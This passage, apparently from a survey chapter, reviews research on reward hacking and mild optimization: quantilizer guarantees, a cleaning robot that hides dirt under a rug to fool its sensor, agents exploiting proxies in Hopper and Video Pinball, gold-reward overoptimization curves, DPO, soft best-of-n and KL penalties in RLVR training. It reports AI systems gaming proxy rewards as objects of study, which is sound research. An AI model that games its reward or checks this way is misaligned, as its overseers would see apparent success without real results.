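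The true-utility gap is negative here because Everitt and colleagues gave the corrupt tile the highest proxy reward, so a maximizer is certain to find it. If that tile's proxy reward were 0.85, an exact maximizer would instead sit on a goal tile and get 0.9 on both measures. A quantilizer with threshold 0.8 would still land on the corrupt tile one time in five, giving U = 0.89 and V = 0.72. The proxy-reward gap would shrink from 0.08 to 0.01, while the true-utility gap would go from −0.72 to +0.18.

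Everitt and colleagues say that quantilization helps only under certain assumptions about the errors. If any true reward and any corruption are possible, every world has a mirror image that looks identical to the agent but in which each true reward r is 1 − r. The agent behaves the same way in both, so its true reward averages one half across the pair, whatever it does. They also note that randomizing would achieve nothing if corrupt states were scattered at random. It helps when the errors are in the states that a maximizer seeks out. That is only one of the possibilities, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways in which true reward can respond to more optimization: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

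### The quantilizer guarantee

If the proxy only ever overestimates true utility, a quantilizer comes with a guarantee, which Carey credits to Taylor. Let k be the reference policy's average overestimate, meaning the average of U − V when the reference policy acts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[U]-\frac{k}{q}$$

A quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Since no action has a negative overestimate, the quantilizer's average overestimate is at most 1/q times the reference policy's, or k/q.

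In the hundred-action example, the proxy overstates the exploit's value by 1.5 and the reference policy takes the exploit one time in a hundred, so k = 0.015. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's inflation is at most 0.15. Its proxy reward is 1.014, so its true utility is at least 0.864. Its actual true utility equals this bound because the only overrated action is in the top tenth, where the quantilizer takes it ten times as often as the reference policy does. For the gridworld with four goal tiles, k is 1/25 and q is 0.2, so an ideal quantilizer with U = 0.92 has a true utility of at least 0.72. With one goal tile, q falls to 0.08 and the guaranteed minimum drops to 0.45, because with fewer good tiles to choose from, the quantilizer picks the bad one more often.

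This result is appealing because k depends only on the reference policy, so a designer can estimate it by auditing ordinary behaviour, without running the optimized system. But the audit may miss a rare exploit. Someone who checked 50 randomly chosen actions from the hundred-action reference policy would miss the exploit about 60% of the time and conclude that k was zero.

Carey also reports Taylor's proof that the guarantee is the best available. No other way of choosing among the reference policy's actions that multiplies some action's probability by up to 1/q can do better in the worst case. A strategy that ever takes an action the reference policy never takes has no guarantee, because the demonstrations don't limit how bad that action could be. According to Carey, this rules out many methods that mix imitation with optimization. When actions form a continuum, the reference policy gives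 each exact action zero probability, so an agent that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly.

The guarantee weakens quickly once the proxy can also underestimate. If V can exceed U by up to c, Carey's version subtracts a further c(1 − q)/q, and k becomes the reference policy's net overestimate. With c = 0.1 and the other numbers from the hundred-action example, this subtracts another 0.9 and leaves a guarantee of −0.036, which is useless when no action is worth less than 0. The guarantee weakens because underestimates can offset overestimates in k. If the 90 lowest-scoring actions were each worth 0.1 more than their score, the top ten could be overrated by 1.05 on average, and k would still be only 0.015.

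Two further results of Carey's favour designs other than quantilizers:

- Suppose the proxy never overestimates by more than c but can underestimate by any amount. The maximizer is then certain of at least its proxy reward minus c, and imitation is certain of the reference policy's average proxy reward minus k. The better of these two always beats the guarantee of a quantilizer in between.
- Suppose the error has no limit in either direction. Then only imitation has any guarantee.

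In the hundred-action example, imitation guarantees a true utility of 0.52 − 0.015 = 0.505. If the designer knew that the proxy never overrated any action by more than 0.5, maximizing would guarantee 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, and mild optimization would give up about half of that.

These are all worst cases. A quantilizer can do well without a guarantee, and in practice an approximate quantilizer can do worse than an exact one is guaranteed to do.

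### Quantilizers that learn from human play

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, using people's recorded play as the reference policy. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by proxy reward and trained a neural network to copy only the top fraction q. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the recordings (the imitator) and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

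| Game | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one per step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish |
| Hopper | Forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

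Forward lean seems a sensible proxy because it correlated with how well the hopper moved in the human recordings, but it stopped being a reliable one once an agent maximized it.

In all three games the maximizer had high proxy reward and low true reward, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward, so the true-utility gap was negative each time. But the plain imitator also avoided the maximizer's failures. Quantilizers clearly improved on the imitator only in Hopper with q = 0.01, and larger values of q added little. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, they did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true when the baseline is the maximizer but not when it is the imitator. Most of the benefit seems to have come from copying people rather than from choosing which recordings to copy.

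The results also don't follow the theory. Of the three games, the guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, because the penalty there can lower the true score but never raise it, yet quantilization did best in Hopper. Carey notes that errors arise because the quantilizer sees only a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and the network copies that sample imperfectly. These errors could be serious, since the top 1% of recordings is about 38 of 3,835 for Hopper, 9 of 901 for Mountain Car and 4 of 380 for Video Pinball, and four recordings are too few for a network to learn much from. In Video Pinball, lowering q didn't even reliably raise the proxy reward, so that test is weak evidence of what a working quantilizer would give up. With only five training runs for each agent, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

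### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A more recent gridworld makes it possible to identify exactly where the proxy and the goal diverge. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) places a cleaning robot on a board of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty, which starts at 20 and can reach 24. True reward counts only the patches that the robot delivers to the bin.

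Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered every patch averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 deliveries. The policy that always carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 deliveries. No policy can score above 24 on the sensor, so the covering policy is an exact maximizer. The proxy-reward gap is 0.1 and the true-utility gap is −3.6, out of a possible 4 on each scale.

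Osei then defined a cost of one for each patch that the robot covers, plus one if it is still carrying dirt when time runs out. Over any episode,

$$\text{gain in proxy reward}=\text{true reward}+\text{cost}$$

This holds because each patch can end in only four ways. A delivered patch adds one to the proxy and one to the true reward. A patch that the robot covers, or picks up and never delivers, adds one to the proxy and one to the cost. An untouched patch adds nothing to any of the three. The cost therefore equals the inflation, so anyone who counts covered patches and abandoned loads can work out the true-utility gap from the proxy-reward gap without counting deliveries. A robot whose cost can never exceed K also has a true reward of at least its proxy gain minus K. This bound holds in every episode, unlike the quantilizer guarantee, which concerns averages.

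Osei didn't train a robot under such a hard cap. Osei trained one robot on the proxy alone and another with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, which makes covering a patch a net loss. Both ended with a sensor reading of 23, but the first made no deliveries and the second made two, so the proxy-reward gap was 0 and the true-utility gap was −2.

The paper's bookkeeping is slightly inconsistent. A reading of 23 means a gain of 3, but Osei's check of the equation lists a gain of 2 for the first robot. The second robot covered nothing but had a cost of 1, so it must have been carrying dirt at the end. According to the text, however, it abandoned none. The true-utility gap is still −2, because it depends only on the deliveries.

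The cause of the improvement is harder to identify, because the penalized robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards that of the proxy-only robot, so the penalty alone was evidently not enough. This also isn't mild optimization, because the robot optimizes its corrected objective as hard as it can. Osei found the exploits and removed the reason to use them, like the engineer in the hundred-action example. Osei also trained both robots on a single layout and says that the equation depends on each patch having exactly one fate.

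### Scaling up from tiles

A quantilizer can choose among 25 tiles because it can visit them all first. In larger problems it has to choose among whole policies, and Everitt and colleagues show that ranking policies by proxy reward and sampling from the top isn't safe. If there are many routes to one corrupt state, most of the top-scoring policies may be different ways of exploiting it. Their general quantilizer avoids this by requiring the candidate policies to collect their reward in different states, but they say it would need too much data, memory and computation for practical use. In the comments on a piece about risk-averse AI from the research organisation Forethought, one of the people behind that proposal calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

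It is easier to soften the choice when the agent acts, by drawing many candidates from the reference policy and not always taking the top one. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a method of this kind on simulated robot arms, using a modern robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The method gives every candidate some chance of being chosen, so it isn't a quantilizer, but the idea is similar.

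At each decision, the policy proposed 75 short action sequences. A verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress, and the researchers deliberately built an error into the verifier's simulation. The maximizer took the top-scoring sequence. The mild design sampled a sequence with probability proportional to an exponential function of its score, which approximates the KL-regularized policy. Both chose from the same 75 candidates, so the proxy-reward gap can't be negative at any decision. The researchers judged the results by how often the robot completed its task without violating a safety constraint, over 600 episodes per setting.

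| Error in the verifier | Maximizer | Best softened choice | True-utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | −4.3 points |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | −4.4 points |
| Noise in the positions of objects | 44.5% | 45.8% | −1.3 points |

These gains are much smaller than in the gridworlds, and even they may be overstated. Each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, so the last difference could easily be due to chance. Khattar and colleagues also tried four degrees of softness on the same tasks, and a different one worked best for each type of error, but a developer would have to choose the degree before knowing which error the verifier had.

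Individual tasks show larger reversals. When the robot had to place a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their reward in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it illustrates the problem well. Across all 60 tasks and all three types of error, taking the top-scoring of 75 candidates still raised safe completion to 47.0%, from 43.8% for the robot policy without a verifier. An accurate verifier raised it to 49.8%. Optimizing the faulty proxy therefore helped on average, and the softest choice the researchers tried lost most of that benefit.

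## KL penalties and best-of-n sampling scored on proxy and gold rewards

No simulator can measure how good a language model's answer really is. People can judge answers, but Gao and colleagues point out that human labels are expensive, and that tracking how quality changes during optimization takes a great many of them because the differences are small. They therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges. Several later experiments copy this design.

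### The gold-reward-model design

1. Take a large reward model that already exists and treat its scores as true utility. Gao and colleagues used one with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.
2. Choose a reference policy. Theirs was a GPT-3-series model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, usually with 1.2 billion parameters.
3. Sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and mark whichever answer the gold model scores higher as the preferred one. They made 100,000 of these comparisons and kept 10% for testing.
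4. Train smaller reward models to predict the preferences. These are the proxies, and they ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
5. Optimize the policy against one proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and score its outputs on both the proxy and the gold model.

In ordinary RLHF, people supply the preferences in step 3, but having them score every output in step 5 would be too expensive. Here the gold model supplies the preferences and scores the outputs, but the optimizer has no access to its scores.

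Measuring the two gaps requires U and V to share a scale, but separate reward models don't automatically score on the same scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every model's scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and set the variance of the gold scores to one. They then rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's probabilities for which of two answers is better.

One example in the paper uses a proxy with 12 million parameters and the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 picks "A sponge", which scores 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Best-of-1,000 picks a confused sentence about tornadoes, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. If best-of-1,000 is the maximizer and best-of-10 is the mild design, the proxy-reward gap is +0.66 and the true-utility gap is −0.82. But best-of-30,000 picks an answer about potholes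 that scores 0.95 and 0.55, and with that as the maximizer, the true-utility gap is +0.07. The gold model is itself only a model, and here it ranks potholes above the better answer, a sponge. Results vary this much on single questions, and the trends appear only in averages over many prompts.

### How gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measure how far a policy has moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the reference policy. For best-of-n they can calculate the divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n. This comes to about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, the largest n they tried. Gold reward, starting from zero at the reference policy, followed these curves:

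$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Gold reward rises at small distances, where the α term dominates, and further out the β term reduces it. The peak is at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n has lost its whole gain by twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning by e (about 2.7) times the peak distance, which correspond to 4 and about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope goes to infinity.

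The best-of-n curve has better support than most fitted curves. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the results beyond 1,000 tested a prediction.

Proxy reward kept rising throughout, eventually roughly in proportion to d, though none of the formulas tried in the paper predicted it well. The proxy-reward gap therefore grows as the maximizer moves to larger d, whether gold reward is rising or falling. A design that stops before the peak loses gold reward. Because the best-of-n curve is a parabola in d, stopping short of the peak loses exactly as much gold reward as overshooting it by the same distance.

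Several things affect the height of the peak or where it falls:

- **Proxy size.** Larger proxies allowed higher gold rewards, with β shrinking smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size.
- **Data.** More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 of them the proxies barely beat chance.
- **Policy size.** A 6B policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2B policy, since it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence and with almost the same inflation. They tried only these two sizes.

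Gao and colleagues link the two constants to two kinds of error. The slope of the proxy reward is greater than α, and they attribute the difference to errors that behave like noise, as in the Gaussian model described earlier. They expect β to come mostly from the proxy inaccurately scoring outputs unlike those in its training data.

Stopping isn't the only remedy for the second kind of error, because a developer can also repair the proxy along the way. Suppose the developer splits a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds, and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

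$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln d+\beta_{\text{RL}}\ln k)$$

Fresh labels would therefore add β d ln k. Gao and colleagues calculated this but didn't run the experiment, and they expect the calculation to fail once the rounds become too short. If it's even roughly right, a mild design should be compared with a maximizer whose proxy is updated with fresh labels, as well as with one whose proxy is fixed.

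The curves also show that a KL budget doesn't measure mildness consistently across methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to get the same improvement and before it overoptimized. A policy can add a lot of KL through changes that affect neither reward, or change its behaviour a lot through a small, targeted shift. The two methods look more alike when plotted by proxy reward, though reinforcement learning starts with more inflation and peaks at a higher gold reward. A developer who chose best-of-n for its low KL would therefore get somewhat less gold reward than from a reinforcement learning run stopped at its peak.

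### A penalty that raised only the proxy

The KL penalty is the most widely used form of mild optimization, but scoring it on proxy reward can be misleading. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy with penalties of various strengths. At any given divergence, the penalized runs had more proxy reward than the run without a penalty, but their gold reward was not measurably higher and depended only on how far the policy had moved.

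Proxy scoring can make a mild design look better than it is, as well as worse. Suppose two designs end at the same divergence, one because its developer stops it there and the other because its penalty makes it settle there. Their gold rewards are the same, so they have the same true-utility gap against any maximizer. But the penalized design has more proxy reward and therefore a smaller proxy-reward gap. A developer who compared the two on the proxy would conclude that the penalty achieves mildness while losing less utility, when all of its apparent advantage is inflated proxy reward.

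By definition, the KL-regularized policy gets the most proxy reward possible at its level of KL divergence, so a penalty should make training raise the proxy more efficiently. The definition doesn't guarantee that the extra proxy reward brings any extra gold reward.

The penalty made the policy settle sooner, which Gao and colleagues liken to early stopping. This can help, because a policy that settles near the peak of gold reward is better than one that goes past it. But on this evidence the benefit comes from where the policy stops, and a developer could get it by stopping an unpenalized run at the same point. They plot the effect on both rewards as curves but don't list the scores, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

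They also warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that control training, and report some evidence that it is. They mostly used the default settings of PPO, their reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO already limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent self, which indirectly slows its drift from the reference policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty did, and they say they don't know why. It is safer to conclude only that a penalized run's higher proxy reward isn't evidence that the penalty improves gold reward at a given divergence, since results from one proxy size and one policy size can't show that KL penalties never do.

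### How much optimization the data can support

To stop optimizing when gold reward peaks, a developer needs to predict where the peak will be, which depends partly on how much preference data the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but didn't find a clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain in gold reward grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

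The argument uses a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over a reference policy that is independent of the rewards then has two upper bounds.

The KL budget sets one limit on the gain, since a policy that has moved at most K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Best-of-n with a perfect judge roughly reaches this limit, because it uses about ln n nats and the best of n normal draws is about σ√(2 ln n) above average.

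The data set the other. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and for a response that nobody has compared with anything, the best available guess is that it's average. So the policy can't do better than to pick the best of the compared responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Together,

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses uses the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking of those responses, or nearly all of it if the labels are noisy. For large budgets, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

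Past K = ln(1 + 2pM), a maximizer can still raise the proxy reward, but the ceiling on gold reward stops rising because the data don't contain the information needed to find better responses. The proxy reward that a mild design gives up beyond this point therefore has little true value. Below this point, a mild design also gives up true utility. A design that uses a quarter of the useful budget has half the ceiling on gold reward.

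The model explains why gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, and for such a proxy every policy's inflation averages zero. Optimizing that proxy further doesn't help, but it doesn't lower gold reward either. With real reward models, gold reward does fall past the peak, which must be because these models fall short of the ideal estimate.

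The experiment updates the gold-model design with larger and newer models. The gold model has 70 billion parameters (Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward), and the proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts come from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4B model and paired them off, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for any n they tried. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, four possible laws fitted the ten data points as follows:

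| Gain grows in proportion to | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. They don't distinguish √log M from log M for the 0.6B proxies, where log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The larger proxies with noiseless labels favour √log M. The abstract's claim of a 97% to 99% fit holds for noiseless labels, but the fit was about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were flipped. The law also held even though the gold scores for individual prompts weren't quite normally distributed.

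Either law implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500, but √log M grows by only 40%.

Only part of the law has been tested. Aouad and colleagues varied M while always tuning n to the best value, so their experiment supports the part about data but doesn't check whether log M is the right budget to stop at. Their largest n corresponds to about 8 nats, whereas ln 300,000 is about 12.6, and nobody knows p for real prompts. They also didn't train any policies. Their alternative to best-of-n reweights the same 8,192 responses to imitate a KL-regularized policy. They plot proxy gains beside gold gains but measure each in its own standard deviations, so the distance between the curves isn't inflation and one gap can't be subtracted from the other.

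### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy on preferences directly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, starts from the formula for the KL-regularized policy. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}+\text{constant}$$

Any policy π therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that π gives more often than the reference policy does. DPO adjusts the policy until this implicit reward predicts which of two answers people preferred. The constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels when their rewards are compared. As before, β controls how mild the optimization is.

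In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization still occurs without a proxy to exploit. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β and about 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries of 256 posts beat the ones in the dataset.

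For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With loose constraints, the 6.9B models tended to do best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1B models began to overoptimize almost at once, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO barely did. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning matched the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, matched them about equally well, so these results don't show which formula is right. With 256 posts, each win rate also has a sampling error of around three percentage points, which would hide small differences in shape.

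These experiments measure only true utility, through win rates judged by GPT-4. They have no separate proxy, so there is no proxy-reward gap to compare with the win rates. The nearest substitutes are the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences, but Rafailov and colleagues found that neither had any discernible relationship with the win rate among models of the same size. A developer tracking them would have had no warning that the summaries were getting worse.

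Part of the explanation is that different policies can fit the preference data equally well. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where the first is preferred to the second in one label and the second to the first in another. The DPO loss is then lowest for any policy that makes those two answers equally likely. A policy that gives each of them half the time has the same loss as one that almost always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated, and gives the other two equally rarely.

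They also tried a more targeted restraint, adding a length penalty to a 2.8B model because preference-trained models tend to write longer and longer answers. The penalty improved the length-corrected win rate but didn't stop overoptimization. At small divergences, where there was little overoptimization to prevent yet, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one.

### Softening best-of-n

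A simpler way to optimize mildly is to keep the model as it is and change how one chooses among its outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies *soft best-of-n*, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λU), much like the softened choice tested in the robot-arm experiment. With λ = 0 the pick is random, which is equivalent to sampling from the reference policy, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

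The paper derives a condition for the best λ. Raising λ moves probability towards the higher-scoring outputs among the n drawn, and the rate at which this changes average true reward is the covariance of U and V under the current choice probabilities, averaged over draws. Raising λ therefore helps only while higher-scoring outputs still tend to be better. HedgeTune, the algorithm the paper proposes, looks for the λ at which this covariance reaches zero. It needs true scores for a sample of outputs, so a good judge has to score that sample at least once.

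A toy example in the paper's appendix gives both gaps exactly for ordinary best-of-n with different values of n. The proxy reward U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to U¹²(1 − U), scaled to peak at 1. True reward rises with the proxy up to U = 12/13, then falls sharply to 0 at U = 1. The average proxy reward of best-of-n is n/(n + 1), and the paper's formula for its average true reward gives the values below.

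| Policy | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (n = 1) | 0.500 | 0.187 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-12 | 0.923 | 0.679 |
| Best-of-80 | 0.988 | 0.318 |

If best-of-80 is the maximizer, best-of-12 has a proxy-reward gap of +0.065 and a true-utility gap of −0.362. But best-of-4 scores 0.123 lower than best-of-12 on proxy reward and 0.180 lower on true reward, so the proxy difference understates the true reward lost by choosing best-of-4 over best-of-12.

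For a test on text, the researchers had a small model write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the order. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ got about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. True reward here means the chance of picking a summary at least 10% better than a random one. Soft best-of-n must have given up some proxy reward, because ordinary best-of-n picks the top proxy scorer from the same n draws, but this result doesn't show how much. As with the gridworld's corrupt tile, the researchers built the flaw into the outputs that a maximizer seeks out.

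A more realistic test used the gold-model design, with a gold model trained on human preferences and small proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Where gold reward rose and then fell with n, soft best-of-n reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and then stayed nearly level. It therefore helped by protecting against too large an n, and a developer who already knew the best n could have used ordinary best-of-n at that value instead. In some runs the proxy was so poor that any selection lowered gold reward, so the reference policy was best. In others, gold reward fell or stayed flat at first and then rose at large n, so stopping early would have missed the later gains.

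### Other ways to measure the distance

If a KL penalty works mostly by stopping the policy at some distance, the choice of distance measure matters. *Correlated Proxies* argues for two changes to the usual KL penalty. The first is to compare the policies' *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there, whereas RLHF normally compares only how the policies act in a given situation. A small difference in actions can lead to very different situations over time, as when a driver who always steers one degree further left soon ends up off the road.

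It also replaces KL with χ², the measure in the earlier bound for correlated proxies. KL depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an action has become, while χ² depends on the ratio itself, so χ² grows far more when a policy starts doing something the reference policy almost never does. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that relied on more extreme scores looks milder because its KL divergence is smaller, but its χ² divergence is about 100 million, against about 100,000 for the other policy. A χ² penalty would therefore be large for both policies, and larger for the one with the smaller KL penalty.

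The researchers tested this in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In each, optimizing the proxy without restraint left true reward lower than the base policy's. Penalizing distance between occupancy measures gave better true reward in all of the environments. The usual penalty on actions was hard to tune in some of them, because settings strong enough to prevent reward hacking left little room to improve on the base policy. Results also depended less on the penalty's strength with χ² than with KL, and χ² often reached higher true reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no better than early stopping, but these results suggest that the method of restraint can matter too, at least in tasks where actions have later consequences.

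*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by a different group, goes a step further. It trains the policy to do as well as possible on the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. Writing u for the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;r\,u-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-u^2}$$

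This bound is tighter than the earlier one. In the hundred-action example with the exploit, it raises the maximizer's guaranteed true utility from −0.03 to 0, which is exactly what the maximizer gets. So a proxy that is right about 99 actions and badly wrong about the one the maximizer takes is the worst case that its correlation allows. The quantilizer's guarantee stays at about 0.56.

In five simulated environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the χ² penalty from *Correlated Proxies*. This comparison favors the new method, which is designed to maximize worst-case return. More informatively, the new policies also had higher average reward and varied less across a wide range of correlations between proxy and true reward.

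The designer still has to choose r. If the proxy is better than the designer assumed, the policy gives up true utility to guard against errors the proxy doesn't make.

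## Tasks where holding back has a real cost

On some tasks the proxy makes very few errors, so there is little to guard against. A program can compare a model's final answer to a competition math problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against tests. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains language models on checks like these instead of on a reward model's scores. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a reward needn't be perfect, but it must be reliable enough that optimizing it improves performance on the real task.

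If a checker accepts every right answer and nothing else, U and V are identical on that task, so the two gaps are equal. A mild design that solves 44% of the problems when a maximizer solves 52% is therefore worse at mathematics, and Goodhart's law does not justify its lower score.

### What developers did with the KL penalty

Many RLVR projects use a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm scores each answer by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. If four answers out of sixteen are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training shifts probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. Standard GRPO also penalizes KL divergence from a reference policy, with weight β. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept this penalty, but several of the many groups that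 tried to reproduce its reasoning model dropped it.

The best-known example is *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, who raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, from near 0% to 50%. They argue that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without moving it far, but a model that learns to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so a penalty for doing so isn't necessary. This argument is weak, because the distance shows that a penalty would change the result but not that it would make the result worse. Their choice of reward is a better justification for leaving the penalty out. They rewarded correct final answers because reward models are prone to hacking, and they rewrote questions to have integer answers so that the checker would seldom misread one.

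Their ablation adds five changes to plain GRPO one at a time, raising the score from 30% to 50%, but dropping the penalty isn't one of them, so the ablation doesn't show its effect. One of the five loosens a different restraint, the cap on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. With the usual cap, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Relaxing the cap took the score from 36% to 38%.

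Other groups dropped the penalty to save resources. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's reasoning models, says that the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference model isn't worth the compute. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two GPUs. *UloRL* (2025) adopted the removal from *DAPO*, along with two of DAPO's other changes. These are sensible engineering decisions, but they don't measure how much a penalty reduces accuracy.

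The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) does test the penalty on its own. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, both with the penalty at β = 0.001 and without it. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model until the two barely diverged, and accuracy on AIME 2024 stopped improving. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares two penalty strengths and finds that β = 0.0001 does better than β = 0.001.

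One likely reason for the cost is that a KL penalty can limit answer length. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that a penalty applied at every token adds up over the whole answer, so it may discourage the long answers in which these models reason. GRPO puts the penalty elsewhere in the calculation, partly for this reason. In an ablation by the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, described in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a KL penalty markedly limited the growth in length and seemed unnecessary for large-scale training.

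Some papers did not find a cost. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), adding the penalty had no noticeable effect on training. *Logic-RL* (2025) kept a penalty and still reported large improvements, and *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used one with β = 0.001 on its verifiable tasks.

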